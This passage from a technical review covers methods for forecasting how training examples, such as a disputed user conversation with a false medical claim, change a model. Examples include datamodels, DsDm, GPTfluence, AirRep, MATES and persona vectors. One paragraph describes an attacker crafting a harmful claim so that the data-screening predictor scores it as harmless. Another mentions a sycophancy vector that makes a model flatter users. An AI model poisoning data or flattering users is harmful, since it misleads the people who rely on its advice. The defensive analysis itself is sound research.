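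*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the number of walks by measuring mixtures of behaviours. If a walk starts from the gradient for medicines plus twice the gradient for cooking, each example's score is its medicine score plus twice its cooking score. After each walk, a forward pass through training calculates how closely each behaviour's scores follow the measured mixture. A few well-chosen mixtures can give rough scores for all the behaviours.

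The paper proposes two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE tries to reconstruct the whole table of scores as accurately as possible, so behaviours with large scores dominate. SPELL gives each behaviour similar importance, which would suit an operator worried about a rare topic. With 500 outputs and 1% of the data removed, SPELL had these LDS values:

| Model | 50 walks | 100 walks | 500 walks, exact |
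|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, photographs | 0.335 | 0.454 | 0.909 |
| Small language model, stories | 0.393 | 0.545 | 0.995 |

Cutting the number of walks by 80% roughly halves the correlation. The operator could use exact walks for the few behaviours that matter most and mixtures for a broad check on the rest.

Gunn's method does most of its computation before anyone chooses a behaviour to measure. During training, it tracks how the model's parameters respond to random combinations of changes in the data weights. Later, given a behaviour and a small set of training examples, it uses those records to predict how deleting the set would change the behaviour. It also tracks higher-order effects, so it doesn't have to assume that the effects of separate examples add up. Because the behaviour can be chosen later, the method would help an operator who learns only after training that the model's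 medical advice matters.

Compute and storage grow roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much of each. Gunn's guarantee also depends on higher-order effects shrinking quickly, and so far the only support for this is a small set of experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model. The method predicts the effect of deleting data used in the run, so forecasting the effect of a new conversation would again require a rehearsal that includes it.

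### Deciding what data to collect

A backward walk can only score an example that exists, since it needs the example's gradient. One way to score future data is to learn a general rule from the metagradients. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained a function that sets an example's weight from its features, such as a numerical summary of its text. They used metagradients to adjust the function so that training with its weights gave a lower loss on a small, trusted dataset. The function can then weight new examples without another backward walk.

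They tested it on reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. On science, mathematics and coding questions, the test loss was 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that used attribution scores to discard examples. They differentiated through whole runs or long segments, and segments of only a step or so gave significantly worse results. But a function of an example's features can't separate two conversations whose features are nearly the same, so it may not separate a fluent false claim about medicines from a fluent true one.

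*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the effects of kinds of example, rather than individual ones, to choose which robot training data to collect. It is designed for robots that will work in places where collecting demonstrations is difficult, such as people's homes. A vision–language model proposes related tasks to demonstrate elsewhere, and human operators or scripted controllers record a few demonstrations of each. MAGIC then estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's loss on a small set of examples from the target setting. GUILD averages these scores for each task, collects another batch of demonstrations for the task with the best average, and recalculates. After several rounds, the vision–language model receives the current ranking and proposes more tasks.

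In simulation, GUILD matched or beat the best alternative on three target tasks. Its average result also beat that of eight roboticists who planned data collection with the same information and budget. With real robots and freely chosen tasks, it improved average performance by about 25% over collecting equally from everything the vision–language model proposed. The real-robot tests covered only four target tasks, with 20 evaluation attempts per trained robot.

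GUILD's forecast assumes that the next demonstration of a task will help about as much as the average previous one. Recalculating after each batch matters because further demonstrations of a task may help less once the robot has seen enough of it. The success rates show that the whole process works, but not how accurately it predicts the effect of any single demonstration.

Lee and colleagues' results give some support for forecasting by kind. Their rankings of individual blocks didn't carry over to other runs, but broader patterns did. Worked arithmetic examples and basic arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful scores. However, the average score for each of these two kinds was close to zero, even though removing all the worked examples reduced the model's test score from 148 out of 200 to 0. An average score estimates the value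 of adding slightly more of a kind of data, so an operator who used it to decide which kinds of conversation to stop collecting could lose data the assistant depends on.

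## Can a datamodel score an example outside its training pool?

Influence functions and metagradients estimate an example's effect from gradients. A datamodel estimates it from the results of many training runs, so it doesn't need the model to have reached a minimum or the training to be smooth. But a standard datamodel can't score an example that none of those runs included, such as Monday's disputed conversation.

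### Fitting a datamodel

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues follow this procedure:

1. Fix a pool of training examples and choose a target, such as one test photograph.
2. Draw a random subset of the pool, and write it as a list with a 1 for each example that is present and a 0 for each that is absent.
3. Train a new model on the subset and record its output on the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
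5. Find the base value and the weights, one for each example in the pool, that best predict the recorded outputs.

The result is a very simple forecast for any subset:

forecast = base value + sum of the weights of the examples present

They record the model's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the datamodel's weights, and the penalty sets many of those weights to exactly zero. Without the penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 training runs made larger errors on new subsets than datamodels fitted to 10,000 runs with it.

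The main experiment used those 300,000 runs, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Another 150,000 runs each used half of a set of 21,404 satellite images. Each CIFAR-10 run took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so all 300,000 took about 59 processor-days. The experiment used the same trained models for all 10,000 test photographs.

On held-out subsets, the Pearson correlation between the forecasts and the average margins was above 0.99. That figure pools all the test photographs, so it is high partly because some photographs are easy whichever subset the model trains on. A harder test was predicting how the margin would change after removing a chosen group of 10 to 1,280 training images, such as those with the largest weights. The correlation in that test was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite images.

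### New combinations and new examples

Suppose a datamodel predicts how often an assistant gives good advice. Its base value is 0.2, and its weights are +0.3 for example A, +0.1 for B and −0.2 for C. For a training set containing A and C, the forecast is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3, even if no earlier run used exactly that set. Example D was never in the pool, so the datamodel has no weight for it. Using 0.3 as the forecast for A, C and D together would mean assuming that D has no effect.

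A datamodel can therefore make predictions for a new subset of the pool, but it can't score an example from outside the pool. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each training photograph appeared in about 150,000 of the runs, so the accuracy on unseen subsets depends on many observations of every photograph in them. Even if D joins the pool, the regression can't separate its weight from the base value unless D is in some runs and absent from others.

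Unseen targets are much easier to handle than unseen training examples. An operator who kept the trained models could test them on a new prompt about medicines and fit a new set of weights without training more models. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) don't need even the new fit in *Task-Aware Datamodel-Based Column Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control*. Their neural network takes a vehicle's recent movements and planned path, and outputs a weight for each of 1,185 short recordings of past driving. It can handle new driving situations, but it has one output per recording, so it can't assign a weight to a new recording.

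A datamodel has this limit because it uses only whether each example is present, not what the example contains. A predictor that reads the content could give D a score.

### Adding the candidate to the pool

The direct solution is to put D in the pool and run more training. Li and colleagues prove that if each item joins each run with a fixed probability, independently of the others, the best linear weight for an item is:

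average output of runs with the item − average output of runs without it

The operator can then easily estimate how many runs are needed. If the output's standard deviation between runs is σ, and half of m runs include the conversation, the weight's standard error is 2σ/√m. Suppose the rate of bad advice varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Estimating an effect of 1 point with a standard error of half a point would take 256 runs. Estimating an effect of 0.1 points with the same relative precision would take 25,600 runs.

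The operator can use the same runs to test many candidates at once. If each run includes all the rest of Monday's data and each of 50 suspicious conversations with probability one half, about 300 runs are enough to estimate all 50 weights with that half-point standard error. Testing the conversations one at a time, with a shared set of control runs, would take about 6,500 runs.

Even so, 300 nights of training is a lot of compute for one evening's decision. The weights also describe average effects when about 25 of the 50 suspicious conversations are present, and adding one conversation alone may have a different effect. By then, the operator has also trained copies of the assistant on each candidate about 150 times, so the method relies on trial runs rather than forecasting a candidate's effect without training on it.

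### Borrowing the weights of similar examples

An idea that takes less compute is to give D the average weight of the pool examples that most resemble it. *Datamodels* provides some support for this, because the training photographs with the largest positive weights for a target usually looked like it and belonged to the same class.

However, the photographs with the largest negative weights usually looked like the target too, but belonged to a different class. Resemblance indicated the size of the effect, and the label determined whether it was positive or negative. Two conversations about the same medicines could share nearly all their words, even though the combination is described as safe in one and dangerous in the other. If their weights are +0.2 and −0.2, averaging them to estimate the weight of a similar new conversation gives zero, which is wrong whether the new conversation describes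 the combination as safe or dangerous.

Redundancy is another problem. When a pool contains many similar examples, removing one changes little, so each gets a small weight even if the group has a large effect. Suppose the pool has a hundred conversations about a common painkiller and none about the two medicines. A weight borrowed from the painkiller conversations would probably understate the effect of the first conversation about the two medicines.

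### Why separate weights can add up

It may seem surprising that adding separate weights works at all, given how complicated training is. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, explain it by splitting the output into parts:

output = base + effects of single examples + effects of pairs + effects of larger groups

The pair effects are what remains after accounting for the single examples, and the effects of larger groups are defined the same way. Saunshi and colleagues define these parts to be uncorrelated. The best linear datamodel then captures the constant and the single-example effects exactly, and its mean squared error is the sum of the squared sizes of the pair and larger-group effects.

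They show that this error must be small if the output is stable when the training set changes. Take two random subsets, where ρ = 0 means the second is independent of the first and ρ = 1 means they are identical. Let s be the average product of the two models' outputs, divided by the average squared output. Then:

error as a share of the average squared output ≤ (1 − s) / (1 − ρ²)

If ρ is 0.05 and s is 0.95, the linear datamodel's error is at most about 5%. A high s is plausible because models trained on two large random samples of the same data usually learn much the same things. Saunshi and colleagues estimated that this error was below 10% for almost half of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

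This measure can overstate a datamodel's accuracy, because the average squared output includes the base value. Suppose a margin is either 9 or 11, with equal probability, and depends entirely on combinations of examples. The linear datamodel would explain none of the variation, yet its error by this measure would be only 1/101, or about 1%. The removal tests in *Datamodels* are better evidence because they compare predicted changes in the margin, and the base value cancels out of a change.

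The linear fit was much worse for images on which the models were nearly undecided. Adding weights can fail badly in such cases, as an example with a threshold shows. Suppose an assistant warns users about the two medicines only if it has trained on at least five of nine relevant conversations, and each run includes each conversation with a probability of 90%. A single conversation matters only when exactly four of the other eight are present, which happens in 0.46% of runs, so each weight is 0.0046. The sum of five weights predicts that removing those five conversations would lower the warning rate by 2.3 percentage points, but the rate would actually fall from 99.9% to zero.

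The weight in this example also depends heavily on subset size. If each run included each conversation with 50% probability, the weight would be 0.27, about 60 times larger. But if the operator trains on all nine, dropping one conversation changes nothing. Ilyas, Park and colleagues found that different subset sizes highlighted different training images for the same target. They suggest that smaller subsets better show the effects of large groups.

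Changing the output the datamodel predicts can help when the threshold is gradual. Saunshi and colleagues point out that a probability levels off near 100%, while a margin can keep rising. Suppose each helpful conversation adds 1 to the log-odds of a warning, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a warning and the probability of no warning. Three conversations would then raise the probability from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%, with the gains shrinking from 23 percentage points to 7. The operator could therefore fit the datamodel to the log-odds of bad advice and convert the forecast back to a percentage.

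A more flexible function can also include joint effects. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports that a nonlinear kernel model consistently had lower error than a linear one, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* represents the joint effects of complementary and redundant groups. Both methods could improve forecasts for new combinations of pool examples. But even a flexible function has no input for D if its inputs only indicate which pool examples are present.

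### Calculating the weights from gradients

Fitting weights by regression is infeasible for a pool of hundreds of millions of documents. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) instead calculate the weights with TRAK, which uses compressed gradients, to choose pretraining data for language models. Their pool was C4, a large collection of web text, which they divided into 217 million pieces of about a thousand words each.

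DsDm trains four small models, each with 125 million parameters, on random samples of 82 million pieces. It then computes the gradient of every piece in the pool and uses it to estimate the piece's weight for each target question. It averages these weights over the target questions and selects the pieces with the lowest predicted loss. Because the predicted loss is a sum of weights, finding the best subset of a given size only requires sorting the pieces by their average weight.

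This gives weights to examples that the models haven't trained on. If the four samples were independent, about 15% of the pool, or 32 million pieces, appeared in none of them. Apart from averaging over the four models, the estimated effect of a piece z on a target t is:

φ(t)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)

Here φ is an example's compressed gradient, Φ contains the compressed gradients of the whole pool, and p is the average probability the model gives to the correct next token in z. Once the operator has the matrix in the middle of the formula, they can score a new conversation from only its gradient and its value of p. But this score is an approximation, much like an influence function, and not a measured effect. *DsDm* doesn't report how accurate the weights were for pieces that were new to all four models.

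The method worked well for choosing data in bulk. Engstrom and colleagues selected data using three target tasks and tested the resulting models on 15 benchmarks. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected data averaged 38.3% accuracy, compared with 36.3% when trained on random data. The higher score matched that of a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random data with twice the compute.

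The gains were mostly in skills close to the targets. Accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. Overall, methods that picked text resembling a chosen source did no better than random selection. Some of the text that DsDm ranked as most harmful for a question-answering task contained questions and answers, and training on the lowest-ranked text gave much worse results than training on random text. These findings are another reason not to assign weights by resemblance.

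The comparison with twice the compute leaves out the compute used to score the pool. By the paper's formula for estimating compute, scoring took about 4.6 times as much as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The method saves compute overall only if a developer trains a much larger model or reuses the gradients for several selections.

### Trying data on a smaller model

DsDm assumes that data which helps a small model will also help a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this by training language models of different sizes on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and data chosen by DsDm. It compared the losses of each small model, or proxy, with those of a 760-million-parameter model trained on the same kind of data.

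One proxy had 57 million parameters and used 175 times less compute. It was only 13 times smaller, but it also trained on less text. These are the R-squared values between its losses and the large model's:

| Test set | R-squared |
|---|---|
| C4, web text | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 0.97 |
| The Pile, mixed text | 0.89 |
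| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 0.65 |

Agreement was weaker for the smallest proxy, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute. Its losses still correlated closely with the large model's on four of the six test sets, but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA. Proxies could be informative even when their answers were no better than guesses, probably because small changes can affect the loss without altering an answer.

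The small models' losses were much higher than the large model's, so these R-squared values must measure how well a fitted line relates the two sets of losses. A proxy can therefore rank datasets, but the operator would need a few runs of the full-sized model to estimate the size of an effect from the proxy's results.

The workable gap in scale differed for other uses. For image classifiers on ImageNet, Khaddaj and colleagues found that TRAK scores from proxies up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest model's results almost as well as its own scores did, with an LDS of at least 0.19 compared with 0.21, though both figures are low. When they used DsDm to choose data for the 760-million-parameter language model, every proxy they tried gave better results than random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used four times less compute.

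This lets the operator compare large parts of Monday's data with little compute. Training a small model takes 175 times less compute, so the operator could train one with all the conversations about medicines and one without them, then do the same for dozens of other topics, using less compute than one ordinary night. The 300 runs needed to estimate weights for 50 suspicious conversations would take about 1.7 nights of compute.

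The evidence is much weaker for those 50 individual weights, because the language-model comparisons covered whole datasets as different as Wikipedia and scientific papers. A single conversation's effect could easily be smaller than the scatter around the fitted line. A small model might also fail to follow a fluent argument about medicines that would persuade the assistant. The operator could use the proxy to choose which topics and conversations to examine further, and then run trials on copies of the assistant itself.

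## Can a predictor learned from past updates score new examples?

Unlike a standard datamodel, a predictor that takes text as input can score any conversation, including one a user wrote an hour ago. The operator would fit the predictor to the results of earlier training, then apply it to Monday's conversations without first training the assistant on them.

### Two numbers for every example

The idea grew out of work on simulating training runs. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, predicted how the loss on a test example would change at each step of a planned run:

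loss after the step = α × loss before the step + β

Each training example has two learned numbers, A and B, for each test example. α is the sum of the A values for the examples in the batch, and β is the sum of their B values.

Multiplying by α lets the simulator represent redundancy. Suppose each batch holds one example, and two examples both have an A of 0.5 and a B of 0. If the loss starts at 100, whichever example comes first lowers it by 50, and the other by only 25. A method that adds fixed scores would predict the same reduction for both.

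Guu and colleagues find A and B by regression on the losses recorded in earlier runs. For their main test, they fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model 32 times on each of two small tasks, each time using 64 examples from the same set of 100. For each task, they fitted the simulator to 20 runs, tuned it on two and tested it on the other ten. The rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses was about 0.89 on both tasks. Adding up gradient dot products along the run gave a correlation of 0.47 on one task and 0.03 on the other.

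This correlation is based on how the test examples rank within one run, so it may be high partly because some test examples are easy whatever the model trains on. The pooled correlation for datamodels may be high partly for the same reason.

Guu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can't score new examples, since no past run provides their A and B. Setting both to zero would distort the prediction. In a batch of four, examples that leave the loss unchanged have an A of 0.25 each, so a new example with an A of 0 would appear to cut the loss by a quarter. They suggest computing A and B from an encoding of the example.

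### Computing the numbers from the text

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, put this suggestion into practice with a simulator called GPTfluence. A small sentence encoder turns the training example z and the test example p into lists of numbers, h(z) and h(p). The simulator then computes:

A = (W h(z)) · (U h(p))

B = (W′ h(z)) · (U′ h(p))

Past runs determine the four matrices W, U, W′ and U′, while the encoder stays fixed. Scoring an example took 0.2 seconds, compared with 153 seconds for a gradient-based method.

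The fixed encoder limits what the simulator can distinguish. Suppose it encodes a false conversation about the two medicines as (1, 0.1) and a true one as (1, −0.1), and the correct values of B are 0.2 and −0.2. The formula gives both values if the first number has a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 2. But the simulator will learn those weights only if the past runs included enough examples that differ in the same way.

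Chai and colleagues tested GPTfluence on runs with new training examples, new test examples, or both. They did this for models fine-tuned on a single task and for models tuned on a mixture of tasks with instructions. One task, RTE, asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the other, WebNLG, asks for a description of structured data. The rank correlations for the final loss were:

| Training and task | Familiar data | New training examples | New test examples | Both new |
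|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single task, RTE | 0.746 | 0.913 | −0.024 | −0.048 |
| Single task, WebNLG | 0.985 | 0.892 | 0.123 | 0.190 |
| Mixture, RTE | 0.644 | −0.082 | −0.011 | −0.047 |
| Mixture, WebNLG | 0.994 | 0.358 | 0.247 | 0.072 |

The GPTfluence paper concludes that its simulator generalises to unseen data, but the table supports this only for new training examples in single-task runs. Even there, the average error in the predicted loss was much larger than on familiar data, rising from 0.15 to 0.51 on RTE and from 0.08 to 1.00 on WebNLG. The correlations were high probably in large part because the test examples were familiar, and the simulator had already learned how difficult they usually were.

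The operator's case resembles the column for new training examples because the probe set stays the same from night to night. The lower two rows are the closer match because the assistant trains on mixed conversations.

A test of finding wrong labels was also discouraging. Chai and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of film reviews and used GPTfluence to choose which to check first. Checking in GPTfluence's order uncovered the wrong labels about as quickly as checking in random order, although correcting them in that order gave better accuracy early on.

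### Training the encoder as well

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) obtained better results by training the encoder too. For their method, AirRep, they drew 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter language model on each subset and recorded its loss on a set of test examples. They then trained the encoder to rank pairs of subsets by how much each helped with a given test example.

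On four datasets kept out of the encoder's training, AirRep averaged an LDS of 0.262. The best gradient-based method scored 0.185, and the same encoder before this training scored 0.077, so ordinary similarity between texts captured little of the effect. These results are stronger evidence than GPTfluence's correlations, because the examples were new and the LDS compares models trained on different data. But an LDS of 0.262 is low, and AirRep learns only rankings, so the operator can't use its scores to estimate how large an effect will be.

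Training the encoder takes a lot of compute upfront. Sun and colleagues estimate that a retrained AirRep takes less compute than a comparable gradient method only after about 475,000 examples, which is more than six weeks of the operator's conversations. They also found that an encoder fitted to the half-billion-parameter model worked about as well as the best gradient methods on models of up to seven billion parameters, so the operator might not need to retrain it for every model.

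*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a more recent paper on simulation, also uses a language model as the forecaster. The model receives the first 20% of a run's loss curve, the run's settings, a description of the experiment and the training code, and predicts the rest of the curve. Like TuneAhead, it forecasts a whole run rather than the effect of one example.

### Learning from trial updates

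Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, fit their predictor to one-step trial updates. They use it to choose pretraining data while a language model is still training:

1. Train the model on random data for 10,000 steps.
2. Take a sample of held-out texts. For each one, run a trial update from the current checkpoint and record how much the loss on a reference task falls.
3. Fine-tune BERT, which is smaller, to predict that fall from the text alone.
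4. Score the rest of the pool with BERT and draw a fifth of it at random, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be chosen.
5. Train the model on the selected texts for another 10,000 steps, then return to step 2 with the new checkpoint.

For a one-billion-parameter model, this took 160,000 trials over 50,000 training steps. The trials would take about 14 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with four days for the training. The trials, the predictor and the scoring together used 11.5% of the total compute.

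Yu and colleagues held back a tenth of the trial results to test the predictor on texts it hadn't trained on. By step 40,000, the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was about 0.7. Predictors fitted once, to a checkpoint of a model trained on random data, never reached 0.5.

The difference between a correlation of 0.5 and one of 0.7 matters to an operator looking for rare harmful conversations. Suppose predicted and true effects both follow bell curves, and one conversation is three standard deviations more harmful than average. If the operator reviews the 1% of conversations with the worst predicted scores, the chance of finding this one is about 38% with a correlation of 0.7 and 17% with 0.5. Both correlations are with the effects of a single trial update, so the predictor also misses any effect that one update doesn't show.

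MATES did slightly better than DsDm, which doesn't refresh its scores during training. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks, and total compute in units of 10^19 operations:

| Model | Random data | DsDm | MATES | Compute, DsDm | Compute, MATES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 44.5% | 44.9% | 45.8% | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 46.4% | 46.7% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 20.0 |

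The standard errors for the nine tasks combine to roughly half a point for each average, so a lead of less than one point over DsDm is suggestive but not conclusive.

The operator would save less compute. MATES can spread the compute for its trials over a huge pool of text, but the assistant receives only 10,000 conversations a night. Suppose that training on a conversation takes three times as much compute as measuring the loss on one probe prompt. Running trials on 1,000 conversations, and measuring the loss on all 200 prompts for each, would then take nearly seven times as much compute as training on a night's conversations. With only the four medicine prompts, it would take about a quarter as much as a night's training. The operator could reuse the results on later nights, but they would gradually go out of date.

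### Better predictions and better data

A more accurate predictor doesn't necessarily select better data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a version of MATES that selects texts by their actual trial results, which removes the predictor's errors. This version came second to a classifier that rates how educational a text is.

However, the ranking of the methods depends on the pool of text they select from. *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used text that had already been heavily filtered. Its larger model scored 0.303 on a set of 22 tasks when trained on MATES's selection, 0.295 on random data and 0.293 on the educational classifier's selection.

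Their own method, Group-MATES, predicts the effects of pairs. It trains a copy of the model on one text and then another, records the combined effect, and fits a predictor that starts from this formula:

effect of the pair = effect of first + (1 − similarity) × effect of second

Similarity runs from −1 to 1. The second text adds almost nothing if the two are nearly identical, and its effect doubles if their similarity is −1. Fitting the predictor adjusts the strength of this correction.

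Group-MATES also uses a first version of the predictor to find texts with extreme predicted effects, then runs more trials on those. One round of this raised the rank correlation by 0.2, which suggests that random samples contain too few unusual cases. On the 22 tasks, Group-MATES scored 0.235 with a smaller model, compared with 0.223 for MATES, but the gap was only 0.307 to 0.303 with the larger one.

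The predictor captured redundancy well but did poorly on pairs that strongly amplify each other, and these pairs may matter most to the operator.

### Forecasting what a model will forget

An operator may also want to know which answers the assistant will start to get wrong. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, studied this for updates that correct a single mistake. They trained a language model for 30 steps on one question it had answered wrongly, then checked which old questions, from a set of 3,600 covering 36 tasks, it no longer answered correctly. They repeated this for many mistakes and labelled each pair of new and old examples by whether the model forgot the old one. The model forgot between 1% and 10% of the old examples.

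Jin and Ren found that correcting a model's answer to one question can make it forget the answer to another with no obvious connection. In one case, correcting an answer about public relations made the model wrongly judge two questions about losing weight to be "not duplicates". A language model gives each possible next word a score called a logit. Before the correction, the logits on the weight-loss example were −2.23 for "duplicates" and −2.30 for "not". The correction lowered both words' logits on the public-relations example by more than 3, which made no difference there because neither word was a likely answer. About a tenth of that change carried over to the weight-loss example, where the logits became −2.63 for "duplicates" and −2.56 for "not", so "not" now had the higher score.

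They compared three main ways to forecast forgetting:

- A frequency rule predicts that an old example will be forgotten if past updates often caused the model to forget it. Its forecast is the same whatever the new example is.
- A logit method learns how much of the change in the new example's logits will carry over to each old example. It requires training on the new example first, to measure that change.
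- A representation method encodes both examples and takes the dot product of the encodings. It adds a term for how often past updates caused the model to forget the old example, and converts the sum into a probability. It needs no update on the new example.

Jin and Ren scored the forecasts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here out of 100. The new examples were not among those used to fit the forecasters:

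| Model and type of update | Frequency | Logits | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, all parameters | 55.8 | 57.2 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all parameters | 48.4 | 40.9 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | 43.9 | 36.5 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 31.4 | 43.0 |

The representation method did best every time, but for the FLAN-T5 models it was less than five points ahead of the frequency rule. Much of its accuracy on those models comes from identifying which old answers are easily lost. This helps an operator choose which old examples to retrain on, but not which new conversations to reject. When Jin and Ren corrected a series of mistakes in BART0, its accuracy on old examples fell by 9.3%. Retraining on random old examples while making the corrections reduced the fall to 5.8%, and retraining on those the representation method selected reduced it to 1.6%.

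A follow-up by Jin and Ren, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), examines the table of how much each new example makes the model forget each old one. A few simple patterns account for most of the table, and they help predict forgetting when the model learns new tasks. In the simplest such table, every row would be a multiple of every other, so measuring a new conversation's effect on a few old answers would be enough to estimate its effect on the rest. The operator would still have to run a trial to make those measurements.

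### Unfamiliar conversations and ageing predictors

All these predictors depend on the examples used to fit them. In a separate test on BART0, Jin and Ren fitted their forecasters on some tasks and tested them on others. The representation method's F1 was 75 on new examples from familiar tasks but only about 50 on unfamiliar tasks. Without the term for past forgetting, the method relies on comparing the content of the two examples. Its F1 then fell from 74 on familiar tasks to 35 on unfamiliar ones, well below the 46 of the frequency rule, which ignores the new example.

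Harmful data may also differ from the data a predictor was trained on. Sun and colleagues tested whether the training examples that AirRep ranked highest had the same safety label as the test example. AirRep was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the encoder it started from. They suggest that AirRep did worse because its training data contained no harmful content.

A deliberate attack would be harder still to detect, because an attacker with access to the predictor could try thousands of wordings of the same false claim and submit the one it scored as most harmless. The tests described here used ordinary text or randomly flipped labels, so they provide almost no evidence about how well a predictor would work against such an attack.

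Predictors also become less accurate as the model changes. Yu and colleagues found that a Wikipedia passage ranked near the very top of a sample of 80,000 texts for usefulness at step 20,000, but had dropped to about 23,000th by step 30,000. When Jin and Ren corrected many mistakes in a row without refitting their forecasters, precision stayed fairly stable but recall fell, mostly because the model was forgetting more examples. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, notes that a small stand-in model's accuracy depends on how stable its relationship with the target model is.

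The operator can check whether the predictor has aged by running trial updates on a random sample of each night's conversations and comparing the results with the predictions. With 200 conversations, the standard error of a correlation near 0.7 is about 0.04, so a fall to 0.5 would be obvious. These trials would take about 5% of a night's compute if they measured only the four medicine prompts. But if one conversation in a thousand mentions the two medicines, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of including no such conversation. The operator should therefore also run a trial update on any conversation that is about a sensitive topic or unlike the data used to fit the predictor, even if its predicted score looks harmless.

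## Can an example's effect be forecast without updating the model?

A learned predictor can score a new conversation without training the model on it, but it learns from earlier updates, which somebody has to run. Other methods need only forward passes, in which a model processes text without changing its parameters. By running the disputed conversation through Sunday's checkpoint, the operator can get the probability the model assigns to each word and its activations, the numbers its layers compute along the way. The operator can also put the conversation in a prompt and see how the assistant's answers change. These measurements describe how the model handles a text now, so they work as forecasts only if that is related to how training on the text would change the model.

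### How far a surprising claim spreads

The simplest of these forecasts uses a single probability. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) studied "priming", in which a model that learns a new fact starts to use it where it doesn't belong. After learning a text that linked the colour vermilion with joy, a model began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

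They built a dataset of 1,320 short texts called Outlandish, which ranges from true facts to randomly shuffled words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician", and there are 110 texts for each keyword. In a separate run for each text, they inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data, with eight examples per batch. They then tested the model on unrelated openings with the same theme, such as the start of a sentence about the colour of sand:

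priming = average of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before training)

Of eight measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability in its own text correlated most consistently with priming, the keyword's spread to other answers. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 spread, while those above that threshold spread very little. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and it appeared after as few as three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. Differences in the keyword's starting probability after the test openings can't explain the pattern, because texts with the same keyword share the same openings and so the same starting probabilities.

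Sun and colleagues also rewrote the 48 texts that caused the most priming, adding explanations that made the keyword less surprising. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. The drop suggests that surprise is part of the cause, though the researchers don't know the mechanism.

Suppose the disputed conversation calls the combination of medicines "safe", and Sunday's checkpoint gives that word a probability of 0.0004. The result suggests that the assistant might start calling other combinations safe too. But the user argues fluently, and a persuasive build-up could raise the probability to 0.05, which would predict little spread to other combinations. The conversation could still do harm, because the models still learned the rewritten texts. The assistant could repeat the false claim about these two medicines without ever calling other combinations safe.

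The operator would also have to choose which word to measure. Every text in Outlandish has a known keyword, but a long conversation contains hundreds of words that might matter.

### Measuring a trait inside the model

Activations allow the operator to ask about a trait rather than a word. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find one from a written description of the trait, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives the steps in detail for altruism:

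1. Write prompts that encourage the trait and matching prompts that discourage it, and collect the model's responses to both.
2. Ask another language model to score each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Keep the pairs in which the first response scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
3. Run each response through the model and average the activations at one layer over all its tokens.
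4. Subtract the second response's average from the first's in every pair, then average the differences.

The result is the vector v. Anthropic checked its vectors by adding them to the model's activations as the model generated text. When it added the sycophancy vector, for example, the model flattered the user.

To forecast the effect of a training example, the operator compares its response, y, with the response that the current model would give to the same prompt, y′. If a(x, y) is the average activation for response y to prompt x, the score is:

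projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Suppose the activations have two entries and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the training response has activations of (3, 1) and the model's own response has (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1) and the score is 0.4. The score is positive, so training on the example should strengthen the trait. Subtracting the activations of the model's own response matters because training on a flattering response changes the model little if the model would have flattered the user anyway.

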